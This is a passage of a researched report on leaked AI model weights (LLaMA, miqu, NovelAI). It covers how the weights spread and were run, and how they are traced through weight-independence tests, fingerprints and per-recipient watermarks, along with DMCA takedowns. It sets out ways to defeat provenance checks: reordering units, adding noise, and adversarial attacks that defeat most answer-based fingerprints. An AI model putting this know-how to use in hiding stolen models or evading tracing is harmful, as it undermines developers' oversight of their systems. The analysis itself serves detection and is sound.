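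Torrents can be slow at first because few people have parts of the files to share. LLaMA's four models have about 118 billion weights in total, or roughly 235 gigabytes at two bytes each. Shawn Presser, who found the leaker's download link, told The Verge that his torrent download would take more than 16 hours, an average of about 4 megabytes per second. The leaker's link delivered the same files from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, fast enough to download them all in 18 minutes.

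Presser put the link into a short script and published it on GitHub as *llama-dl*, under the username shawwn. He said he had wanted to fetch the weights directly "instead of dealing with a torrent". He timed one full download at 19 minutes and 21 seconds. At 2:43 a.m. US Central time, he reported that Meta had closed the link. By 3:58 he had copied everything to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and pointed the script there, so people who ran it no longer needed anything from Meta.

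He chose R2 because it charges nothing for downloads, while most cloud companies bill by the gigabyte for data that leaves their servers. At five cents a gigabyte, for example, sending out one full set of LLaMA would cost about $12, and a thousand sets nearly $12,000. shawwn assumed that thousands of people had used his copy. To check it against the torrent, he opened the downloaded folder in a torrent program. The program accepted the files as complete and began sharing them immediately, which meant they matched the originals.

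The mirror ran at about 40 megabytes per second, slower than Meta's link. By then the torrent had sped up to about 11 megabytes per second. The table shows download times at these speeds for the full set, two compressed LLaMA files and a hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights.

| Files | Size | Meta's link (220 MB/s) | Presser's mirror (40 MB/s) | Torrent on 4 March (11 MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
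| All four LLaMA models | 235 GB | 18 minutes | 98 minutes | 6 hours |
| Smallest LLaMA, 4-bit | 3.9 GB | 20 seconds | under 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Largest LLaMA, 4-bit | 38.5 GB | 3 minutes | 17 minutes | 1 hour |
| Trillion-weight model | 1,000 GB | 76 minutes | 7 hours | 25 hours |

A mirror is easier for the developer to act against than a torrent, because a company with a legal department runs the servers. Meta later sent GitHub a takedown notice against llama-dl. But anyone who had finished downloading could set up another mirror or keep the torrent going.

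### Fitting the model on a laptop

A full copy of LLaMA was of limited use to someone with an ordinary computer. Presser said running the largest model usually took eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that such chips retailed for $8,000 or more each.

Quantisation cut these requirements sharply. To store weights in 4 bits each, a program divides them into small groups of, say, 32 and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.08 to 0.07, the levels can be 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0437 becomes 0.04. The program saves the level number for each weight and one step size for the whole group. Thirty-two weights at 4 bits plus a 16-bit step size come to 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight instead of 16.

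On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA with 4-bit weights on a MacBook. According to its first instructions (*llama.cpp*, 2023), he had "hacked" it together in an evening and had tested only the smallest model. A user who already had the model files needed one command each to convert them to the program's format, quantise them and start the model.

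By June, according to a later version of the *llama.cpp* instructions, 4-bit storage reduced the 7-billion-weight model from 13 gigabytes to 3.9 and the 65-billion-weight model from 120 to 38.5. (These gigabytes are slightly larger than a billion bytes, so the largest model's original size is listed as 120 rather than 130.) Each model needed as much memory as its file size, so a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory could in principle hold the 4-bit version of the largest LLaMA.

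Compression reduced quality only slightly. Gerganov's project measured the loss by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next token in a test document, so a lower score is better. For the 7-billion-weight model, the most compact 4-bit format raised perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16, about 4 percent. The 13-billion-weight model scored 5.39 in that format and took up 6.8 gigabytes. It predicted text better than the uncompressed 7-billion-weight model at about half the size, so people with limited memory were better off compressing the larger model than running the smaller one uncompressed.

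Willison had the smallest model running on his laptop on the night of the release and the next larger one by the following morning. On 12 March, another programmer ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, at about ten seconds per token, so a short paragraph would have taken a quarter of an hour. Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that a Pixel 6 phone took 26 seconds per token on 13 March and that an older Pixel 5 took one second by the next day.

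Meta had little chance to intervene at this stage. llama.cpp contained no weights, and its rules banned links to model downloads. The software was also useful to people Meta had approved. Justine (2023), a programmer who helped make it load models faster, wrote that many people who had signed up for LLaMA had struggled to run it on their own devices.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Presser explained that to ask LLaMA about relativity, users had to type the beginning of a sentence on the subject and let the model finish it. He hoped a clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within about a year.

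A Stanford team published a fair approximation a week later, on 13 March. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed some of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model and had it write more like them until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the examples, which took three hours on eight rented A100s and cost less than $100.

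Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the other model's 89 times. A test this small, run by Alpaca's own makers, can't establish that the two models are equally good, and the team admitted that Alpaca made things up more often. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Still, Alpaca was much more convenient to use than the model it was built from, and it cost under $600 to make.

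The Alpaca team let the public try the model on a website while it waited for Meta's guidance on releasing the weights. The website had a content filter and put a hidden statistical mark in the model's text. The team later closed it because of hosting costs and weaknesses in the filter. But the team had already published the 52,000 examples and the training recipe, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could make a similar model. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that "bad actors" could do so too, but judged that the benefits to research outweighed this risk.

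Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, soon published such a remake. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that his Alpaca-LoRA could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a correction to them. A typical grid of weights in the smallest LLaMA is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can build a correction with the same dimensions by multiplying a 4,096-by-8 grid by an 8-by-4,096 one. These two grids hold 65,536 numbers in total, 0.4 percent as many, so the file to share is also much smaller.

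On 30 March, the Vicuna Team (2023) announced a chatbot made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training cost about $300. The team claimed that the chatbot reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, and added in a footnote that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific".

LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, released only "delta weights" to comply with Meta's licence for LLaMA, according to its code page, *FastChat*. A delta is the difference between a weight in Vicuna and the corresponding weight in LLaMA. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03, which is useless without the original. A user with LLaMA could add the two together to get Vicuna. This protected Meta only as long as Meta controlled who had LLaMA, because a leaked copy worked just as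 well as an approved one.

### What needed the leak

Much of this activity could have happened without the leak. Alpaca and Vicuna were made by university researchers, a group Meta had invited to apply for access, so they probably had approved copies. The Stanford team consulted Meta and thanked it, and LMSYS designed its release around the licence. Gerganov could also have written llama.cpp with an approved copy, though it is unclear whether he did.

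The leak did much more to enlarge the audience. In his llama.cpp instructions, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, Willison told readers they could get the weights by torrent or request them through Meta's form, which required a research purpose and a wait. Without the torrent, Vicuna's deltas and Stanford's recipe would have been useful in practice mainly to approved researchers, and fewer volunteers would have tested and improved llama.cpp. Some volunteers would presumably have worked on other open models instead, but Presser, who had helped start EleutherAI, thought LLaMA was much better than those.

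Later work on miqu and NovelAI depended much more directly on the leaks. Outsiders had no approved way to get either model at the time, so anyone who fine-tuned or merged one had to start from the leaked files or something made from them.

### Expanding miqu's compressed weights

The person who leaked Mistral's miqu model posted it in quantised form, with each weight rounded to one of a limited set of levels. This made the model easier to run but harder to fine-tune. Fine-tuning changes weights by tiny amounts, and rounding erases any change much smaller than the gap between levels. Common training software also expected a different file format.

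A user called 152334H therefore expanded the best leaked version, a 5-bit file, by calculating the value that each stored level represented and writing it in 16 bits. This increased the size of the 70-billion-weight model from 48 gigabytes, at about 5.5 bits per weight, to about 140 gigabytes. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a page from a company that hosts models, dates the expanded version to 30 January, the day before Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

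In the earlier example, 0.0437 was rounded to 0.04. With 5 bits there are 32 levels instead of 16, so the typical error is smaller. Expanding the rounded weight gives 0.0400, because the missing 0.0037 was not saved. Fine-tuning can then move the weight to 0.0412 or any other value that suits the new training examples, which may make up for some of the damage.

Compression probably did little damage to the model. In llama.cpp's tests on the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, 5-bit storage raised perplexity by 0.3 to 0.6 percent, less than for the 7-billion-weight model. If that pattern holds at 70 billion weights, Mistral withheld very little of its model's quality by giving customers a compressed copy.

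By 6 February, hobbyists had a fine-tuned version of miqu called Senku, trained on a public set of instructions. ShinojiResearch's *Senku-70B-Full* reports a score of 85.09 on EQ-Bench, the test of emotional understanding on which miqu had come close to GPT-4. Featherless' *Senku-70B-Full* (2024) calls Senku the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4 on that test. The achievement is narrow, because the prompt format that produced the score also cut Senku's result on a set of school maths problems from 77 to 71. The new format also fixed a fault in the expanded miqu, which sometimes failed to signal the end of an answer.

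ShinojiResearch offered Senku both as a complete model and as a separate file of changes, and placed the changes in the public domain. It had the right to do that, but it could not give away Mistral's part of the complete model by labeling the whole model public domain.

Other hobbyists made new models without any training. The author of wolfram, in *miquliz-120b-GGUF*,

 a page about one such model, interleaved layers from the expanded miqu with layers from another 70-billion-weight model. The result had 120 billion weights. Each layer takes in and passes on a list of numbers, so a layer from one model can feed a layer from another if the lists are the same length and the two models use them in similar ways. Others then quantised the merged model again so that it would run on home computers.

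Mistral could have asked Hugging Face to remove each of these models, since many had "miqu" in their names and descriptions. But it left even the original leak online, so the models derived from it were fairly safe from removal.

### NovelAI's model in later merges

Hobbyists who make images more often merge models by averaging their weights. In an equal mix of two models, each new weight is halfway between the corresponding weights in the old ones. Mixing the result equally with a third model reduces the first model's share to a quarter. Averaging tends to work for models fine-tuned from the same original, because corresponding weights still have similar functions. NovelAI's leaked models were based on Stable Diffusion, so hobbyists could merge them with the many others they had made from it.

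Anything V3, a popular anime model, is the most frequently mentioned descendant of NovelAI's leaked model. A guide on Aituts calls NovelAI's model its predecessor and says people later used Anything V3 to create every major anime model. The guide is weak evidence, since it dates the leak to November 2022 instead of October and "every" is surely too strong.

*Anything ink*, a page by Anything's own author, provides better evidence. It says that a replacement called V3.2++ uses "other base models" and therefore works poorly with LoRA add-ons made for NovelAI's model and its derivatives. It recommends version 5 to people who want to use those add-ons. The original V3 and version 5 therefore likely descend from NovelAI's model, though the author does not quite say so. Comparing the weights directly would be a stronger test.

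Some model makers don't know what their own merges contain. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user who wanted to avoid the leaked weights asked what a model was built from. Its maker replied that NovelAI's model was not the base but could have come in through a merge, and that he had forgotten which models he had used. Someone could therefore run part of a stolen model without meaning to.

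Models derived from a leak are no easier to remove than the leak itself. When one repository for Anything V3 lost most of its contents, the user starwarrior asked in *What happened* how to get the old version back, and another user pointed to a preserved copy.

### Hardware, code and skill

A lack of skill can hold a leaked model back, but sometimes only briefly. In the first days after the leak, many people on Twitter thought LLaMA was bad. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code. He thought the code chose words too randomly, and it had no penalty for repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. He changed the settings, got much better answers and published the improved code on 7 March. Other users then only had to download his version.

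Missing code could be a greater obstacle, but usable code was available for the main leaks. Meta had published the program for running LLaMA. Miqu was a retrained Llama 2, so existing software could run it. NovelAI had made significant changes to Stable Diffusion, but *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), an economics paper on the leak, notes that the intruder released the company's training code along with the model. Someone who obtained a closed frontier model without its code might have to work out an unfamiliar design from the weights alone. That would be hard for a hobbyist but much easier for a rival laboratory or a government with its own AI engineers.

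Hardware is the most obvious limit on running a leaked frontier model in 2026. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the trillion-weight model in the table is only an illustration. At one byte per weight, it would need at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more for the calculations in progress. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would take up about 560 gigabytes and fit on eight chips. An A100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2023, according to Presser, so eight would have cost about $16 an hour. Most people couldn't afford to rent them continuously, but a small company or a criminal group could.

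A model several times larger would need several such servers with fast connections between them, and someone who knew how to divide the work. Casual use of the kind that followed the LLaMA leak would then be unlikely, at least until hardware became cheaper or someone used the model to train a smaller one. Estimates of what a leaked model requires can go out of date quickly. Willison wrote in March 2023 that GPT-3 would need several A100s even if an outsider could obtain it, but at 4.5 bits per weight, its 175 billion weights would take up about 98 gigabytes, which two of those chips could hold.

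These obstacles matter less to the people most likely to steal a frontier model. A state that can break into a leading AI company can probably also find a few dozen chips. It couldn't recruit volunteers like those who improved LLaMA, because asking strangers for help would reveal the theft, but it could pay its own engineers and take its time.

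## Tracing a leaked copy to its source

When a leaked model appears online, people want to know whether the files are genuine, which model they contain and who leaked them. Outsiders established within days that the leaked LLaMA files were genuine. Many suspected that miqu came from Mistral but could not prove it before Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed it. Neither Meta nor Mistral has publicly named a leaker, although each may have had a way to find out whose copy was leaked.

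### Comparing the files with an official copy

The simplest way to authenticate a leaked file is to compare it with one from the developer. A computer can do this by calculating each file's hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one weight is different. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked LLaMA with Meta's official version and told The Verge that they matched.

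As a second check, Shawn Presser compared the torrent with files from Meta's servers. A hoaxer would have had to put fake files on those servers to fool him.

These checks were possible because Meta had given so many people official copies. Only Mistral and a few customers had the model that leaked as miqu, and they had good reasons to keep quiet, so everyone else had to judge it by its behaviour.

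### Clues from a model's behaviour

According to VentureBeat, one clue was that miqu used Mistral's prompt format, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A model usually works best with the format it was trained on, but Mistral had published its format with its open models, so anyone could have fine-tuned a model to use it.

Test scores were even weaker evidence of miqu's origin. The Decoder reported that miqu beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, in some tests, and beat every model except GPT-4 in one. If miqu had been a copy of Mistral Medium, the two should have scored about the same, apart from small differences caused by quantisation and test settings. Even matching scores would not have proved a link, since unrelated models can score the same.

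Similar answers are better evidence of copying than similar scores, but they can also mislead. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) cites research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. Distillation also makes answers similar, because it trains one model to imitate another. A derived model can also behave differently from its source. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further, but CodeLlama's next-token predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of the original LLaMA do, even though Meta had trained LLaMA separately.

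Unusual knowledge is stronger evidence of a model's source. In 2024, people tested a model called Llama3-V on oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and found that it could read them, a rare ability it shared with a MiniCPM model. Llama3-V turned out to be an uncredited derivative of the MiniCPM model, and its makers withdrew it. This method works only if someone knows of something unusual to test for.

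No comparable oddity is known for miqu. Its format, scores and name made Mistral a good guess for its source, but someone could have produced much the same clues by fine-tuning Llama 2 on answers from Mistral's API.

### A statistical test for shared weights

Comparing the weights directly gives much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that calculates how likely a similarity between two models would be if they were unrelated.

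The test's null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence may overturn, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. They are independent if each developer trained a model from scratch, starting from a separate set of random numbers. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts instead from weights that someone has already trained.

The order of a leaked copy's hidden units is evidence of which model it came from. A language model has thousands of these units in each layer, each with its own row of weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, wouldn't change the model's answers. Which unit learns to do what depends largely on the random weights the model has before training. Fine-tuning changes the weights somewhat but leaves the units in their places.

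The test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each row of weights in one is to each row in the other. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Pair every unit in the first model with a different unit in the second so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether units in the same position have been paired, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair.
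4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

Suppose a layer has only five units and the best pairing is 1–1, 2–2, 3–4, 4–3 and 5–5. The differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If the pairing is 1–4, 2–1, 3–5, 4–3 and 5–2, the squares add up to 24 and r is −0.2. With five units, a high correlation could easily be luck, but a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336, and chance alone would rarely move r more than 0.02 from zero.

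A company that retrained a model from scratch on the same data would probably get many similar units, but in a different order. Every order is equally likely at the start, so the units' positions would match the original's only by chance. A distilled model also tests as independent if its developer started from new random numbers, so the test can distinguish copied weights from imitated answers.

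Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models of the same design on the same data, but with different starting weights and in a different order. After 18 billion tokens, the p-value was 0.819, which gives no reason to think the models were related. They also tested 21 published models that shared the design of the smallest LLaMA. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible, including pairs with a mathematics model that had received 750 billion tokens of extra training.

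The researchers' comparison of miqu with Llama 2 70B gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, close to the smallest number that ordinary software can store. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design but came from a separate training run, had a p-value of 0.571. The leaker had posted only quantised files, so the researchers must have used a version that someone had expanded, and the rounding from quantisation did not hide the match.

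This result supports Mensch's statement that Mistral had retrained Llama 2. It does not show that Mistral did the retraining, since anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 and trained it further. The test also can't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. Mistral could have settled the question by comparing miqu with its own files.

Someone could defeat this version of the test by reordering the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that pairs the units twice, using two different calculations within the layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering affects both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. The second version lacks the first one's mathematical guarantee, but it showed no sign of excess false alarms on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

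Zhang and Goldstein designed another test, which compares the numbers that represent each token inside the model. They tried to defeat it by adding random noise to those numbers in a small Qwen model. With noise as large as the original numbers, the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50 percent to 27 percent, barely better than guessing. The test still found an almost perfect match, so a thief who tried to hide a model this way would ruin it first.

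They also found two models with the same random starting numbers matched even after training on different data. A match could therefore arise innocently if two developers used the same software and random seed, the setting that determines those numbers. This is unlikely for a large commercial model, but an accuser should rule it out.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its new model, Pangu Pro MoE, from another company's weights. Huawei had said it trained the model, which has 72 billion weights, from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and enlarged it. Anyone could download Qwen2.5-14B, so this was a dispute about credit and honesty rather than a leak. But a developer might use the paper's fingerprinting method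 to look for its stolen model inside a competitor's product.

HonestAGI's method is much simpler than the tests above. Each layer has four grids of weights that handle attention, the part of the model that relates the words of a text to one another. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of each grid, which measures how widely its weights are spread. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer. The group then rescaled the curves and measured how closely the curves of different models rose and fell together.

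Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, while most pairs among the twelve models HonestAGI compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also showed close matches between models known to be related, including one that Alibaba had enlarged in much the same way that Huawei allegedly enlarged Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. This could explain a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, which zhangxinyue (2025) described as another part of the accusation. Developers can reuse a competitor's open-source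 code without using its weights. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

The fingerprint is weak evidence because HonestAGI did not establish how often unrelated models would look this similar. Its comparison group was small, and each curve has only as many points as the model has layers. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, which makes a high correlation easier to get by chance. Two developers who chose similar designs and training settings might also get similar curves. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) later tested the method on unrelated models and found that their scores clustered at the high end, so the method could not distinguish them from related models.

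Zhang and Goldstein reported a more favourable result, measuring 99.6 percent accuracy for HonestAGI's method on LeaFBench, a public collection of models for testing fingerprints. However, LeaFBench includes no enlarged or trimmed models, so this result is weak evidence that the method can detect the kind of change HonestAGI alleged. Zhang and Goldstein listed Pangu as a model of "unclear origin". The resemblance was a good reason to run a stronger test, but it was not enough to prove the allegation against Huawei.

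A dishonest accuser could also manufacture a match. HuRef, another fingerprint, depends partly on the text the tester feeds into the model. *SELF* (2025), which promotes a competing method, showed that carefully chosen text could make an unrelated Qwen model look very similar to Llama 2. In a legal dispute, a court would therefore need to know who chose the inputs and how. The first test by Zhu and colleagues is safer because a developer that trained its own model normally can rely on the p-value without trusting whoever supplied the other model.

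### Links and watermarks for each recipient

Every recipient of a model has weights with the same fingerprint, so the developer can find out which one leaked them only if it gave each recipient a copy that differs from the others.

The download link that the leaker left in the LLaMA torrent could have been used to trace the leak. Presser, writing as shawwn, supposed that Meta generated a separate link for each approved person. If so, the link would identify the person to whom Meta had sent it, but a colleague or someone who had broken into that person's email could have used it. The leaker could also have avoided being traced this way by deleting one small file.

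Meta probably did not mark the weights themselves. If Di Ferrante's official copy came from a different link than the leaked copy, and the two copies matched exactly, Meta had sent both recipients the same weights. In that case, Meta could trace the leak only through the link or its download records.

A watermark in the weights is harder to remove because it is part of the model. A developer can make one by changing many weights very slightly. For example, a developer might secretly choose 10,000 weights for each customer and raise or lower each by 0.001, following a list of pluses and minuses. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones. For each customer, it then reverses the sign of the differences marked minus on that customer's list and averages all 10,000 differences. The average is about 0.001 for the customer whose copy leaked and close to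 zero for the others.

The mark has to survive whatever people do to the model after it leaks. Quantisation to levels 0.01 apart can move a single weight by up to 0.005, five times the size of the mark. But these errors mostly cancel out over 10,000 weights, leaving a typical error in the average of 0.00003. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but those changes should be unrelated to the secret list. An equal merge with an unmarked relative would halve the average to 0.0005, which the developer could probably still detect.

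Another way to trace a leak is to train each copy to give an odd answer to a secret question. The developer can check for this mark by asking the question, even if the suspect model is available only through a website. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 1,024 pairs of questions and odd answers on unmarked models and found that most models gave the odd answer to most questions less than 10 percent of the time. Asking several questions reduces the risk of a false accusation. If an unmarked model had a 10 percent chance of giving each odd answer, independently of the others, it would give at least five out of ten only about once in 600 tries.

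Designers of these marks have usually checked that they survive ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ten methods of identifying a model by its answers against someone who had its weights and was trying to avoid detection. Every check failed for eight of the methods, including the one in *Scalable Fingerprinting*, and 94 and 65 percent of checks failed for the other two. The model remained useful to ordinary customers throughout.

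These attacks assume that the developer can only send questions to a model running on someone else's server. If a leaker posts the weights publicly, as the miqu leaker did, the developer can download and inspect them and run the model as it likes. Planted questions are therefore more reliable against a careless uploader than against a company that runs a stolen model as an online service.

Mistral has not published how it marked miqu. In the discussion on Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had evaded the watermark by quantising the model. If Mistral's partners received only a quantised version, as another user claimed, Mistral could have added the mark after quantising the model, or checked beforehand that the mark would survive quantisation.

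Mensch also did not say whether each customer's copy had a different mark. If every copy had the same mark, it could show that the model was Mistral's but not which customer had leaked it. Outsiders can't check either possibility without knowing what to look for. Even if there was no watermark, claiming there was one might have helped Mistral by making other customers more careful.

### Using the result

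If a watermark identifies one customer, the developer can enforce its contract, but the customer would need its own access records to work out which employee was responsible. Mensch blamed an employee, so he probably had some information besides the watermark. An intruder could also have stolen the customer's copy, in which case the watermark would still identify the right customer even though no employee was to blame.

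Developers have to decide how much to tell recipients about the marks. A warning may deter some people, but it also encourages a determined leaker to look for the mark. Neither the LLaMA link nor the watermark that Mistral said miqu contained prevented a leak, though the leakers may not have known that their copies were traceable.

To trace a leak, the developer also needs a copy of the weights to examine, or at least a running model. It has neither when a government keeps stolen weights on its own computers. When a copy appears in public, strangers may have downloaded it before the developer finishes comparing the marks, and finding the leaker does not delete those copies.

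## Takedown notices and copyright claims

Developers have mostly tried to remove leaked files by sending copyright complaints to the websites that host them. Meta did this after the LLaMA leak, Anlatan after the break-in at NovelAI, and Anthropic in 2026 after it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Stability AI, however, withdrew its complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Mistral left miqu online. Hosts usually act on such complaints without deciding whether they are valid, which matters for leaked models because it is doubtful that copyright protects weights.

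### How a takedown notice works

The takedown procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law passed in 1998. A single copyright claim can bring damages of up to $150,000, so a website with millions of users would face a huge risk if it were liable for everything they uploaded. The law protects hosts from this liability if they remove material when a copyright owner complains. In its guide to the law, GitHub says it checks that a complaint contains the required information and leaves the two sides to argue about the merits.

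On GitHub, a complaint goes through these steps:

1. The copyright owner confirms that it owns the work and that the copy is unauthorised, then sends a notice identifying both.
2. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some files, GitHub first gives the user about one business day to change or delete them.
3. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which GitHub forwards to the owner.
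4. The owner then has 10 to 14 business days to show GitHub that it has filed a lawsuit.
5. If the owner does not sue in time, GitHub restores the repository.

People who send notices must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. GitHub's complaint form also requires them to swear that the information is accurate. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be made to pay for the damage it causes. These penalties are meant for people who lie, so a company that sincerely believes it owns a copyright in its weights risks little by claiming it, even if a court might later disagree.

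A fork is one user's copy of another user's repository, and a popular repository can have thousands. GitHub disables forks only if the takedown notice explicitly includes them, a policy it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). The copyright owner normally has to list each fork. If the original and its forks number more than 100 repositories, however, the owner can state that it has checked a representative number and believes that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original. GitHub may then disable the whole network.

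### Meta's notices over LLaMA

Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice on 20 March 2023, 17 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared on 4chan (Meta, 2023). The notice, written by a company called OpSec Online, named one repository, Shawn Presser's llama-dl, and alleged that all or most of its forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories, including llama-dl.

llama-dl was a short script that downloaded LLaMA from Presser's storage on Cloudflare, and its forks were copies of that script, so none of them needed to contain any weights. Meta covered this in its notice by accusing GitHub's site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property. US law can hold people responsible for helping others infringe copyright, so a script was a possible target. But disabling the script on GitHub did not delete the files on Cloudflare's servers, and anyone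 who had already saved it could keep using it while those files remained there.

Presser filed a counter-notice saying that copyright did not cover the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report. GitHub restored the material, and Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. This account is second-hand, but it matches GitHub's procedure, under which GitHub restores a repository if the complainant doesn't sue.

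It is less clear what the counter-notice argued in detail. A draft dated 31 March 2023 was posted online with blanks for the sender's name and address, below a request that reads like a prompt for a chatbot. It gives four reasons why copyright should not protect LLaMA, and they vary in quality:

- Most of the training data was already in the public domain. This is wrong, because text that anyone can read online is usually still under copyright.
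- A neural network learns facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover. That is true of facts and ideas, but Meta was claiming the file, not the facts.
- The information in the model and its expression have "merged". Courts use this rule when there is only one sensible way to express an idea, whereas many different sets of weights could make an equally good model.
- Weights are functional products of a mathematical process. This is the strongest argument, and two academics later developed it at length.

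Meta had good reasons not to sue, regardless of what Presser finally sent. A lawsuit could have led a court to rule on whether Meta owned LLaMA's weights, and Meta might have lost. Winning would only have removed a script for downloading files that were also available by torrent.

Other companies have also chosen not to sue in disputes unrelated to AI. *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* reports that GitHub restored a fan-made Grand Theft Auto modification after its developers objected to a complaint from Take-Two, the games' publisher, and Take-Two didn't sue.

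Meta also sent complaints to Hugging Face, including one about a Space, a small web application that runs on Hugging Face's servers. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, posted the complaint publicly, wrote that the company was investigating, and asked Meta and the Space's owner to comment. The post linked to a second discussion on another user's LLaMA repository. Someone soon replied that the link was dead, so Hugging Face or the owner had probably removed that repository. The Space's page stayed up, but the application no longer ran.

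### Anlatan's notices over NovelAI

Anlatan's complaints began before Meta's and were narrower. On 12 November 2022, five weeks after announcing the break-in, the company sent Google two notices saying that notebooks on Colab were distributing its leaked checkpoints. A notebook is a web page containing code that visitors can run on Google's computers, so people without a suitable graphics card could use one to run NovelAI's models. In one notice, Anlatan said that Google's complaint form would not accept the notebook's address. Both notices listed a file on Google Drive instead.

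Anlatan (2022) complained to GitHub on 30 November about one repository and 23 forks, which it listed individually. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names, while the main repository and the other seven forks used the vaguer "ImageAI". The owner had probably renamed the main repository, perhaps to attract less attention, since Anlatan said it had caught the same user once before. GitHub contacted some or all of the owners and gave them a chance to make changes before disabling anything.

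This notice had a firmer legal basis than Meta's because it covered a copy of Anlatan's backend code as well as links to the leaked models. Copyright ordinarily protects code written by programmers, so Anlatan could have the code removed even if it had no rights in the weights. Anlatan also listed the forks and so took responsibility for its claim against each one, which would have been much harder with several thousand.

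Anlatan probably never made a claim against the models that hobbyists merged from its own. The main evidence that it did is a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, whose title alleges copyright infringement by the anime model Anything V3 and mentions a $500,000 fine. The anonymous user who opened it cited the two Google notices as proof, but those notices are about notebooks that distributed the leaked files themselves. Other users replied that Anlatan had sent no complaint about Anything V3.

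A complaint about a merged model would have been harder to defend. Anlatan would have had to show that copyright protected its weights, and that enough of the protected part remained after someone averaged them with other models.

### The Claude Code takedown

Anthropic's 2026 leak involved code, which makes the copyright claim stronger, but the takedown went much more badly wrong. On 31 March, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that included a source map, a debugging file that links the compact code shipped to users to the code its programmers work on. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data.

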